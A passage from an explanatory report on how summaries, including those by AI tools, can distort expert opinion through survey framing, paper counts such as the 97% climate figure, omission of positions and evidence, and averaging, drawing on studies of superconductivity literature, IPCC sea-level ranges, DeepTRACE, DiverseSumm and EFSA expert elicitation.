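| Audience at a Harvard event | Much the same as the line above | 50% |

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Grace and colleagues cite the first two results from an earlier study by Karger and colleagues. The last comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the difference largely to the audience being self-selected, along with changes to the question and two more years of progress in AI. That audience was not a panel of experts. The gap between superforecasters and AI researchers is harder to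 dismiss because both groups have relevant expertise, one in forecasting and the other in AI. Anyone summarizing what "experts" think has to choose between them or report both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports separate results for 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

A report can misstate the results of even a careful survey. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%. The report originally presented this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert who was sure that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to call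 it rapid.

### The 97% figure for climate change

The most famous count of papers is the source of the claim that 97% of climate scientists, or climate papers, agree that humans are causing global warming. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts and sorted them by whether each one endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, rejected it, expressed uncertainty or took no position.

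Two-thirds of the abstracts (66.4%) took no position. Another 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Most of the dispute since then has been about what to divide by what:

| Abstracts counted as agreeing | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All endorsements | Abstracts taking a position | 97.1% |
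| All endorsements | All abstracts | 32.6% |
| Only those stating that humans caused most of the warming | All abstracts | 0.3% |

In *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'*, Legates and colleagues preferred the count in the last row. They were right that "humans are causing warming" is a weaker claim than "humans caused most of it", and people who cite the 97% often confuse the two. But their denominator includes abstracts that don't address the question, so their count treats silence as a failure to agree. A paper on coral or crop yields has no reason to restate the cause of warming in its abstract, even if its writers accept that humans caused most of it.

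Cook and colleagues had a way to test this. They asked authors to rate their own papers in full, and about 1,200 of them rated 2,142 papers. Only 35.5% of these papers took no position by their authors' own reckoning, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Much of the silence in the abstracts was therefore just brevity. (The authors who replied were volunteers too, so this check has its own non-response problem.)

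The economist Richard Tol objected to the sample of papers and to inconsistencies between the volunteers. His own correction lowered the figure to about 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that this implied hundreds of papers rejecting a human cause, which nobody had found. Tol did not dispute that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) later took a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical papers. Agreement is above 99% whether papers that take no position are counted as agreeing or left out.

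In this case, a survey gave a similar result. Myers and colleagues (2021) received answers from 2,780 Earth scientists, about a quarter of those they invited. Of the whole group, 91% thought that human activity was the main cause of recent warming, as did 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts. Agreement between two methods with different weaknesses is better evidence of consensus than either percentage alone. The phrase "97% of scientists" is still careless, because the original figure concerned papers and the survey figure depends on which scientists are meant.

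Even members of the original team shorten the result to 97% of "relevant climate papers" (Cook, BaerbelW and colleagues, 2026). A reader would have to know the original study to realise that "relevant" excludes two-thirds of the abstracts. The tallies that some literature search tools display also depend on which papers are left out, usually with less explanation.

### Looking for disagreement in citations

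Counting papers for and against requires a specific claim. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, instead looked for signs of dispute on any subject. They searched more than four million English-language articles for sentences that cite other work, and counted a sentence as a sign of dispute if it contained a cue such as "controversy" or "contradict". In many cases, the cue also had to be close to a word such as "results" or "studies".

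About 0.3% of the citing sentences matched. The rate was highest in the social sciences and humanities, at roughly 0.6%, and lowest in mathematics and computer science, at 0.06%. These figures are useful for comparing fields or finding papers that attracted controversy, but they are far too low to measure the amount of disagreement. A physicist who thinks a rival's paper is wrong may write that "further work is needed", or may not cite the paper at all, and the search misses both cases. The search also matches sentences about controversies that the field settled long ago. Because the method counts sentences, it cannot distinguish a dispute between two equally large camps from the objections of one persistent critic.

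### Scoring papers with a language model

Language models have made it practical to identify the positions taken in far more papers than volunteers can read. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on a dispute in physics about superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind the electrons into pairs. Some materials, such as the copper compounds called cuprates, superconduct at temperatures too high for that explanation, and physicists have argued about the reason since the 1980s.

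The team found 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. A language model, GPT-5 mini, scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"), guided by 25 expert-made examples. About 30% of the papers, 5,446 in all, scored above zero for at least one mechanism. One paper can support several mechanisms, so these papers had 9,740 non-zero scores, an average of 1.79 each.

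The results look sensible, and specialists would recognise the history they show. Crystal vibrations are the dominant explanation in the early literature. They become less dominant after the discovery of the cuprates, when magnetic fluctuations and strong repulsion between electrons become popular explanations. It is harder to say how well the scores measure disagreement.

One problem is that the scale has no negative numbers, so a paper that argues against a mechanism gets the same lowest score as a paper that never mentions it. The volunteers who rated climate papers had separate categories for rejection and silence, and the dispute over the 97% figure shows how much that distinction matters.

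Papers can also appear to disagree because they are about different materials. A study that explains superconductivity in magnesium diboride by crystal vibrations does not contradict one that explains it in cuprates by magnetism. Counting both in a single total makes the field look divided, even though the studies answer different questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore analyse each family of materials separately. They suggest that finer divisions, for instance between cuprates with different chemical doping, might reveal more.

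To test robustness, they took 50 random papers and repeated the scoring with reworded instructions, paraphrased abstracts, different settings for randomness and five different OpenAI models. The distribution of scores and the ranking of the mechanisms stayed largely the same, and changing the model made the most difference. But they drew the 50 from the full set, in order to check that irrelevant papers still scored zero. If the sample was typical, only about 15 of them supported any mechanism, which is a small base for nine scores. The tests also measure consistency rather than accuracy. Five models from one company could misread a hedged abstract in the same way. (A separate study, in which specialists graded AI answers about cuprates, comes closer to a test of accuracy.)

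The result also depends on how much each paper counts. In part of the analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied a paper's score by its number of citations and by the average, over the methods it uses, of

e^(−0.05 × (2026 − t))

where t is the year in which a method was introduced. A method from 2016 gets a weight of 0.61 and one from 1986 gets 0.14, so the newer method counts about four and a half times as much. A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100. After this reweighting, cuprates showed more support for explanations based on charge density waves, which are regular ripples in the density of electrons. One can defend favouring newer techniques, but 0.05 is a choice, and no physicist changed their mind between the two versions of the map.

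Cheng and colleagues describe what they recovered as the "belief structure" of the field, but it is a map of what influential papers supported, which may differ from what physicists believe. As in any count of papers, prolific authors count for more, and physicists who think that nobody knows the answer may not be counted at all. Papers from the 1960s remain in the cumulative totals even if their authors later changed their minds or died. Selecting by citations favours ideas that attracted attention, and the method cannot distinguish approving citations from critical ones, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Authors may also write up a mechanism because it fits their data, without believing that it is the full explanation.

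The map could still show a reader which explanations a summary has left out and which experiments each explanation relies on. It cannot show what proportion of physicists favour each explanation, because that would require a survey. The twelve authors admit that complete consensus would be extremely hard to reach even among themselves.

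## Omission: positions and evidence that summaries leave out

Every summary leaves out material, most of which readers don't need. An omission is an error when it removes a real position on the question or the evidence for that position. A practical test is whether a reader could learn from the summary that anyone holds the position. Even a phrase as short as "about a third disagree" passes this test, although it doesn't explain why they disagree.

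If a user uploads ten papers on a theory and none is by a critic, the summary can cover all the positions and evidence in those papers and still omit a great deal from the field. Anyone with the papers can check the summary against them, but checking it against the field requires a survey of experts or a complete review of the literature, so few experiments have attempted it.

Summaries also differ in what they omit. A summary can leave out a whole position, such as the view among some experts that a drug is useless. It can mention the position but omit the reasons, as in "some experts remain sceptical", which gives the reader no way to judge the sceptics' case. It can leave out extreme but serious estimates, for instance by giving a forecast as 2 to 4 when a few well-qualified forecasters say 10. Or it can report a finding without the later work that overturned it.

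Majority framing always omits the other positions. A summary can also omit the majority view, for example when it follows the slant of a question whose premise most experts reject.

### The 2007 sea-level range

A well-known case of a summary omitting extreme results predates language models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes long reports with a short summary for governments. Its 2007 summary projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The panel had a separate range for each of six emissions scenarios, and these figures run from the bottom of the lowest range to the top of the highest. Each range covered only the middle 90% of model results.

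Most of the projected rise came from water expanding as it warms. For the ice sheets, the IPCC (2007) assumed that the extra ice flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate, adding about 3.5 centimetres. The range therefore excluded any further acceleration. In the full chapter, the IPCC also considered two alternatives. If the extra flow was temporary, the rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If the flow increased in proportion to global temperature, the upper bounds would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher, bringing the highest scenario's from 59 to about 76 centimetres. The IPCC considered these effects too poorly understood to say how likely they were.

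*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that governments also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus "may exclude or downplay". Its main example, according to long extracts in the environmental magazine Grist, was sea level. The panel's 2007 report gave a narrower range for sea level rise than its 2001 report, with a lower upper bound, even though rapid changes in the ice sheets had already had a significant effect on sea level. The 2001 summary had also estimated what the West Antarctic ice sheet might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention this ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

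In a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Solomon and colleagues replied that several of these statements were misleading. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* did mention the possible extra 10 to 20 centimetres and added that "larger values cannot be excluded". The panel also attributed the narrower range to a different treatment of the uncertainties, which would have narrowed the 2001 range too. Oppenheimer and colleagues maintained in their *Response* (2008) that the numerical ranges did not account for faster ice flow, and they distinguished the numbers in a prominent table from the qualifications in the text.

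The panel can fairly defend its range, since a careful reader could have added the 20 centimetres to the 59. But people quote a number more readily than the sentence that qualifies it, and anyone who repeated only "18 to 59 centimetres" left out the possible extra rise. *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart by the environmental centre GRID-Arendal, avoids this by showing the model range as a dark bar and the possible extra contribution from ice as a lighter extension. The missing West Antarctica estimate is a clearer omission, because nobody could have worked it out from the summary.

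Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed the drive for consensus. A later study based on interviews and documents, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer's *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), gives a more mixed explanation. New information had made the panel's authors less certain about West Antarctica, but so had the way the panel chose its writing groups and the way those groups worked together. (Oppenheimer is an author of both, so they are not independent.)

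Leaving out a poorly understood process can be a serious mistake. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite forecasts of ozone loss, which scientists had made since 1974 using models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out another class of reactions that most researchers had discounted. These reactions turned out to be necessary to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985.

### Missing evidence about superconductors

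AI systems can omit evidence simply because the relevant papers don't use the words in the question. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues found this when they tested AI systems on the disputed physics of cuprates, the copper-based superconductors (*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, 2025).

A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions, some with widely accepted answers and others still in dispute. The team collected the references from 15 review articles, added 28 recent papers, and used a language model to separate experiments from theory, which left 1,726 experimental papers. Six systems then answered the questions. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini searched the web, while NotebookLM and a retrieval-augmented system that the team built answered from these papers.

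Nine of the experts graded the written answers without knowing which system had produced each one. They scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) on four criteria: balanced perspective, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. To get a good score for balance, an answer had to alert the reader to different viewpoints where physicists disagree.

NotebookLM scored higher than all four web-based systems on balance, completeness and evidence, and slightly higher on brevity. The team's own system had the same papers but did worse than NotebookLM on text, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its simple method of finding passages. They conclude that grounding answers in vetted literature improves them. This is plausible for evidence, since the web-based systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed papers. It is harder to establish for balance, because the team also instructed NotebookLM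 to summarise the "major different perspectives or points of view", and the experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the papers. Google makes NotebookLM and employs several members of the team, although the blind grading reduces the risk of favouritism.

Even the best answers had large gaps. One question was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a transition between two phases of matter at absolute zero that might explain some of their strange behaviour at higher temperatures. The experts listed ten lines of evidence that a full answer should include. NotebookLM's answer clearly included two of them, electrical resistance that rises in proportion to temperature and a peak in specific heat. It also mentioned changes in the Hall coefficient, which is related to the number of charge carriers and is relevant to two more of the ten.

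The printed answer includes no evidence from quantum oscillations, X-ray diffraction, ultrasound or thermopower (the voltage that a temperature difference produces). Guo and colleagues shortened the answer for publication, but they too say that it covers only a small subset of the ten. A reader would learn that the theory exists but would think the evidence for it much weaker than it is.

Key papers in the database were missing from the answer. These papers did not mention quantum critical points, and the systems relied heavily on similarity of wording. A specialist knows that a measurement can bear on a theory even when the paper reporting it does not mention the theory. Curating the sources does not solve this problem, because the search still has to connect each paper with the question.

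The systems also omitted work that had overturned an earlier claim. They cited early evidence that electrons in one family of cuprates form pairs with s-wave symmetry, but not the later papers that revised this conclusion, even though those papers were also in the database. This kind of omission is especially hard to notice because the citation is real and the sentence may describe the cited paper correctly.

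The team collected the answers in early December 2024, so the scores apply to systems that are now two years old. Some of the experts noticed that newer models wrote better text before the study was published. Several also got better answers by asking follow-up questions, but the grading did not cover follow-ups.

### A test with newer tools

Newer tools can still leave out important work, even when they have every paper. In the study of the Spanish plume, Al Kalbani and colleagues could identify what was missing by comparing each synthesis with the published review, which the tools had no access to. The prompt prohibited unproven claims of consensus and required the tools to list the main claims on each theme, along with any sources that contradicted or qualified them. It also required them to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions.

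| Tool | Words written | Articles cited, of 102 | Substantial articles cited, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 16 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 13 |
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 18 |

Codex mostly omitted recent articles. It cited 11 of the 12 substantial articles published before 2020 but only two of the six published since. If one of those recent articles had corrected an older one, the synthesis could easily have repeated the error. The searches and Claude Code's synthesis were both skewed towards recent articles, so there is no general tendency here to correct for.

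A summary can cite an article and still omit its most important point. One of the two expert reviewers observed that none of the syntheses mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa. This is central to the debate about where the plume's air comes from, so a reader would not have understood what the two sides were arguing about. The omission is a matter of fact, although the reviewer had led the published review and, as Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge, may have been too close to the subject.

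The strict prompt may have contributed. Al Kalbani and colleagues note that its rules penalised unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretations, so the tools were cautious. Instructions meant to prevent false claims of consensus could therefore also make a tool less likely to explain how two groups of papers conflict. The study could not test this because it used only one prompt.

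### Answers that follow the slant of the question

A missing position is easiest to detect when a question has two obvious sides. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine configurations of public AI systems on 168 leading questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The topics came from ProCon, a website that presents arguments on both sides of public controversies. The reported results are as of August 2025.

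To label an answer, a language model splits it into statements and sorts them into those that agree with the slant of the question, those that disagree and those that are neutral. The answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side, even if every statement is neutral. A report with fifty statements in favour and one against would therefore not count as one-sided.

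The table shows the results for the deep research systems. An answer counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and the judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings.

| System | Average statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com Deep Research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% |
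| Gemini Deep Research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% |

These rates are high, given that one opposing statement would usually have been enough to pass. More than half of GPT-5's reports failed, even though they were by far the longest. Cautiously worded answers can still be one-sided. None of Copilot's answers counted as overconfident (last column), but nearly all were one-sided.

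GPT-5 Deep Research's answers to two questions about bottled water suggest that the missing arguments were not hard to find. When asked why bottled water should be banned, it wrote a report that mostly argued for a ban. When asked why bottled water should not be banned, it argued against one, citing a university where a ban had increased the number of plastic bottles thrown away. The wording of the question therefore determined which arguments a reader saw.

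The evidence that the AI judge agrees with people is incomplete. Its confidence ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators on 100 answers, and its ratings of whether a source supported a statement correlated at 0.62. Neither check covers how the judge sorted statements into for and against, which determines whether an answer is one-sided. If the judge often classified mild objections as neutral, the true rates of one-sided answers would be lower than reported.

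A more basic objection is that an answer must give two sides to pass the test, whatever the question. Where nearly all the evidence points one way, an answer that gives one side may be right, and adding the other could create false balance. Someone who asks for the case for a ban may want only that case, perhaps to prepare for a debate. An answer can also pass while omitting a third option, such as the tax on all single-use plastic drinks containers that GPT-5's report against the ban mentioned. The rates are therefore better evidence that these systems follow the slant of a question than that their answers misrepresent experts.

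### Common and rare answers

An older experiment on news articles shows which answers summaries tend to omit when a question has more than two. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built DiverseSumm, a dataset of 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles. A language model wrote questions that the articles answered differently and extracted the answers, other software grouped the answers by meaning, and human annotators checked the results. On average, each story had about two and a half questions and each question had between three and four distinct answers, for a total of eight to nine answers per story.

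Human evaluators found that GPT-4's summaries included about 37% of these answers, or roughly three per story, but judged nearly 96% of its sentences faithful to the articles. The summaries would therefore have scored well on a check that looks only for false statements. GPT-4 could not process ten full articles at the time, so it worked from five sentences selected from each. That limit doesn't explain much of the shortfall, because a version of GPT-3.5 that received the full articles did no better, at 36%.

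Huang and colleagues found that answers that appeared in many of the ten news articles were more likely to reach the summary than answers that appeared in few. The more faithful models also drew more on the first and last articles than on those in the middle. If the same holds for research papers, summaries are more likely to omit a minority view because few papers state it, and its inclusion may also depend on where the software places those papers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure both patterns, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of people. They also warn that results from news may not apply to academic papers.

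*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 of the DiverseSumm stories, people rated the human references 0.38 points more informative than the average model summary on a five-point scale. For new summaries that people wrote without AI, the advantage was 0.44 points. The new summaries are the safer comparison because no model could have seen them in training, and because Huang and colleagues' references were lists of questions and answers rather than prose.

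Liu and colleagues did not count how many of the distinct answers each summary included, so their study does not show whether the 37% has improved. It probably has, given how much the models have changed, but informativeness ratings are not enough to confirm this, because a summary can be informative about the main story and still omit a view that only one article reports.

Across five datasets, human summaries beat model summaries on informativeness 71% of the time, and still did so 69% of the time after each model reviewed its draft for errors and omitted claims and then revised it. The gap was also wider for longer sources. In a dataset of scientific papers rewritten for the public, AI judges rated the human versions 0.18 points more informative for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points more informative for the longest third.

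## Averaging: middle positions that few experts hold

A summary can draw on every source and still lose their positions by averaging them into an intermediate one. A writer can do this with numbers, by reporting the mean of several estimates, or with words, by calling a treatment "moderately helpful" when half the sources call it useless and half call it excellent.

Averaging often does no harm. If ten engineers estimate a flood's height at between 0.7 and 0.9 m, a report of 0.8 m is close to each estimate. It may also be more accurate than most of them, because some engineers will have guessed too high and others too low. If their errors are independent and of similar size, averaging n estimates divides the typical error by √n. With 25 engineers, the typical error of the average is a fifth of that of a single estimate.

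Errors that experts share do not cancel in this way. Suppose half the engineers rely on one theory and half on another. Asking more engineers from each camp only brings the mean closer to the midpoint between the two theories' predictions, a value that neither theory predicts.

### A wall for the average flood

In an invented example, a town asks 20 experts how far the worst flood of the next fifty years will rise above the quay. Ten expect an offshore sandbar to survive and predict 0.2 m. The other ten expect it to wash away and predict 1.4 m. The average is 0.8 m, which none of them expects whether or not the sandbar survives. The median does not help, because with an even split every height from 0.2 to 1.4 m counts as a median.

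Suppose a flood wall costs €1 million per 0.1 m of height, a flood over it causes €100 million of damage, and the town thinks each camp has an even chance of being right.

| Wall height | Building cost | Town floods if | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | €2 million | the sandbar goes | €52 million |
| 0.8 m | €8 million | the sandbar goes | €58 million |
| 1.4 m | €14 million | never | €14 million |

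The 0.8 m wall costs €6 million more than the lowest wall and keeps the town dry in the same circumstances, so it is never the best choice, however much damage a flood would do. The town should build the lowest wall if the damage would be less than €24 million and the highest if it would be more. A report that gave only the average would hide this choice.

The loss from a flood depends mostly on whether water comes over the wall, so the average is not a sensible target for the wall's height. It would give the lowest expected loss if the loss grew with the square of the gap between the wall and the flood, in either direction.

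A linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities instead of their best estimates, also shows both camps. If each expert is certain of one height, the averaged probabilities are 50% for 0.2 m, 50% for 1.4 m and 0% for 0.8 m. "The average expert view" can mean either calculation, but here only the average of the best estimates is misleading.

### The discursive dilemma

Taking a majority vote on each claim can also produce a position that nobody holds. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) begins with an example from legal scholarship. A court of three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach. Another thinks the defendant's behaviour would have been a breach, but that the contract was invalid. The third thinks there was both a valid contract and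 a breach. Two of the three judges accept each premise, but two of the three find the defendant not liable.

With three premises, the result can be even stranger. List and Pettit illustrate this with workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. The table applies the same pattern of answers to three experts considering a flood barrier. Each expert would build it only if all three premises held.

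| | Serious flood likely? | Barrier would hold? | Town can afford it? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A summary assembled claim by claim would correctly report that most of the three experts expect a serious flood, most think the barrier would hold and most think the town can afford it. Most readers would conclude that the experts favour building the barrier, but all three oppose it. AI systems that extract findings one at a time and then combine them can make this error if they do not track which combination of views each expert held.

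A summary can report the percentage of experts who accept each claim and still describe a combination of views that few of them hold. When two-thirds of a group accept each of three claims, the share who accept all three can be anything from zero to two-thirds. The guaranteed minimum is 100% minus the sum of the percentages who reject each claim, so if 90% accept each of ten claims, there may be nobody who accepts all ten.

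How often the paradox occurs depends on how opinions are distributed. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) cites work by List on conditions under which the probability of the paradox tends to 1 and others under which it tends to 0. Both can happen in a large group whose members accept each of two premises independently with probability p. Most members will accept each premise if p is above 0.5, but the share who accept both, and therefore the conclusion, is p², which is below half unless p is above about 0.71. If 60% accept each premise, only 36% accept the conclusion, but if 80% accept each, 64% accept the conclusion and the paradox disappears. In real fields the paradox is probably rarer than this calculation suggests, since experts who accept one part of a theory tend to accept the rest.

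List and Pettit also prove that no procedure can accept every combination of rational individual views, count all members equally, treat all claims alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A court can avoid inconsistent judgments by voting only on the premises or only on the verdict, or by overriding the majority on one premise. Belief merging, a family of formal methods for combining conflicting sets of beliefs, offers other solutions. A summary does not need to reach a verdict for the group, so it can simply report that all three experts oppose the barrier, each for a different reason.

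### An agreed judgement that is not the average

Some official bodies do need a single judgement from experts who disagree. One is the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food and animal feed risks. In *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2023), it considered whether various heat treatments make pig protein safe to feed to poultry and farmed fish. Seven experts judged how likely each treatment was to reduce spores of the food-poisoning bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* by a factor of 100,000 in more than 99% of cases.

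Each expert first gave a probability range independently. The experts then met to agree on a range for each treatment. They had to decide what a "rational impartial observer" would conclude after seeing the evidence and the individual judgements and hearing the discussion. Under the instructions, this consensus was not an average or a compromise in which some experts defer to others.

The experts disagreed widely about heating the material to 125°C for ten minutes. The record gives six of their initial ranges, along with the reasoning that each expert described:

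| Expert | Initial range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0–1% | The statistical model |
| A | 0–5% | Mainly the statistical model |
| E | 33–66% | The model, allowing for underestimation |
| B | 95–99% | The model with and without extrapolation |
| C | 99–100% | The model and data on botulism spores |
| G | 99–100% | All the evidence, allowing for underestimation |
| Agreed range | 66–100% | |

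The midpoints of the six ranges average about 58%, which is "about as likely as not" (33–66%) on EFSA's scale. Only one of the six experts initially held that view. The average also lies outside the range the group agreed on.

The model gave this hotter treatment almost no chance of success because it had no data above 105°C and did not extrapolate. In the discussion, Expert C pointed out that the treatment was equivalent to more than 24 minutes at 121°C, when three minutes is enough for the more heat-resistant spores that cause botulism. After hearing this, Experts A and F, who had started near zero, agreed to the higher range. An average of the initial answers would have given a third of the weight to the two estimates they abandoned.

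Another agreement in the record looks less principled. For the case of 90 minutes at 95°C, expert B's initial estimate was 10–33% and expert E's was 66–90%. The experts suggested upper limits of 90%, 80% and 66% before settling on 25–75%, which is centred on 50%. This result is hard to distinguish from a compromise, although the wide range at least shows the reader that the experts were unsure.

Other EFSA panels have started from an average despite the rule. In *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, the panel opened each discussion with a proposed consensus based on the mean of the experts' median estimates. The experts had explained their individual judgements at the start of the session, but the proposal may still have drawn them towards the middle. In *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides*,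 the experts were considering four probability distributions, and the facilitator added a fifth with tails between those of the other four.

*Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* explains that the rule against averaging comes from the Sheffield method. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, list Sheffield, Delphi and Cooke as the three standard methods at EFSA. EFSA does not reject averages altogether, since Cooke's method combines estimates by formula, giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

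An average can also serve as a check on the discussion. In *Pain score distribution*, a 2026 study of two kinds of elbow replacement, the facilitator calculated a linear pool, or average, of the surgeons' individual distributions but did not show it to them. The pool could help the facilitator notice if the group agreed on a much narrower distribution without good reason.

### Summaries of film reviews and medical trials

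Unlike EFSA's experts, who could question one another, a language model that summarises documents has only the text. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether the overall verdict of such summaries matches the balance of the documents. Their first collection covered about 9,000 films on Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of 27 critics' reviews per film and a short summary by the site's staff. Their second contained about 2,600 systematic reviews of medical treatments, covering 16,500 clinical trials.

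For the films, the team used software to score how positive each summary was, then compared the score with the percentage of critics who liked the film. The correlation was 0.84 for the human summaries and 0.90 for GPT-4's. For the other 14 systems, all smaller or older, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.79.

For the medical reviews, software classified whether each summary reported a significant effect, and the team compared these labels with the combined statistical result of the trials. The labels matched that result for 64% of GPT-4's summaries and 69% of the human ones. The experts who wrote the human summaries could see the combined result, so many of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the classifier.

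DeYoung and colleagues then shuffled the documents, which should not affect a summary. The tone of the film summaries changed with the order, and some medical summaries switched between reporting an effect and reporting none. GPT-4 was among the most consistent systems, but its summaries also varied.

A summary should change when the mix of documents behind it changes. To test this, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted a growing share of the positive ones, from 10% up to all of them, then did the same with the negative ones. Most systems reacted too little, and the tone of their summaries shifted much only after a large change in the reviews. GPT-4's correlation in this test was only 0.68. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries. This is plausible for GPT-4 because the prompt included the film's title, so the model could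 have drawn on training data about the film's reception.

The medical version of this test removed trials so that the combined result changed from an effect to no effect, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, little better than chance. However, all 139 reviews in this test had conflicting evidence, so they were already harder than the full set.

These experiments are often relevant to averaging, but they do not measure it directly because the target was itself an average. If half the critics love a film and half hate it, "a decent film" and "critics were sharply divided" could get the same score, although DeYoung and colleagues say a good summary should convey the division. As the mix of reviews changed, the systems tended to swing between clearly positive and clearly negative summaries, which is closer to picking a side than to averaging. GPT-4's instructions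 may have encouraged this, since they asked for an "opinionated summary" by a professional critic.

The team's proposed remedy would, if anything, encourage averaging. A model writes several different summaries, and the method selects the one whose tone is closest to the average of the reviews. This raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.88 for one system. But when a film divided critics, the method could well select a lukewarm summary over one that described the division.

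Averaging is especially unhelpful in peer review, where an editor has to decide what to do when referees disagree. Li, Hovy and Lau (2023), in *Summarizing Multiple Documents with Conversational Structure for Meta-Review Generation*, collected about 15,000 sets of referees' reports on computer science papers, along with the summaries senior reviewers wrote. In 13.6% of cases, two referees' ratings were more than four points apart on a ten-point scale. The models Li and colleagues tested, including their own, had difficulty recognising and resolving these conflicts. Like GPT-4, those models are more than three years old, so the scores in both studies are a poor guide to current systems.

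### A simulated panel of forecasters

Some researchers have tried using language models in place of a panel of experts. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate 2,368 economists in a replication of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each had a short biography and made forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment in 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. The real survey had fewer than 60 forecasters in a typical round.

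The simulated panel's median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's. Over the rounds up to 2023, its average error for the following year's inflation was 0.95 percentage points, against 1.00 for the human median. But the two panels differed greatly in how much their members disagreed. The table gives the spread in a typical round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Standard deviation, simulated | Standard deviation, human | Interquartile range, simulated | Interquartile range, human |
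|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| Growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.000 | 0.700 |

The standard deviation of the human forecasts was about six times that of the simulated ones for next year's inflation, and about 24 times for long-term unemployment. An interquartile range of zero means that at least half of the 2,368 simulated economists gave the same number. The simulated panel gives a good estimate of what forecasters expected, but makes them look nearly unanimous.

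The experiment's design probably explains some of this. Every simulated economist received the same recent data, the same central bank statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. A model that repeated those medians would be fairly accurate and show no disagreement. Human forecasters could look up the same figures, but they also have their own models and reasons for distrusting the consensus.

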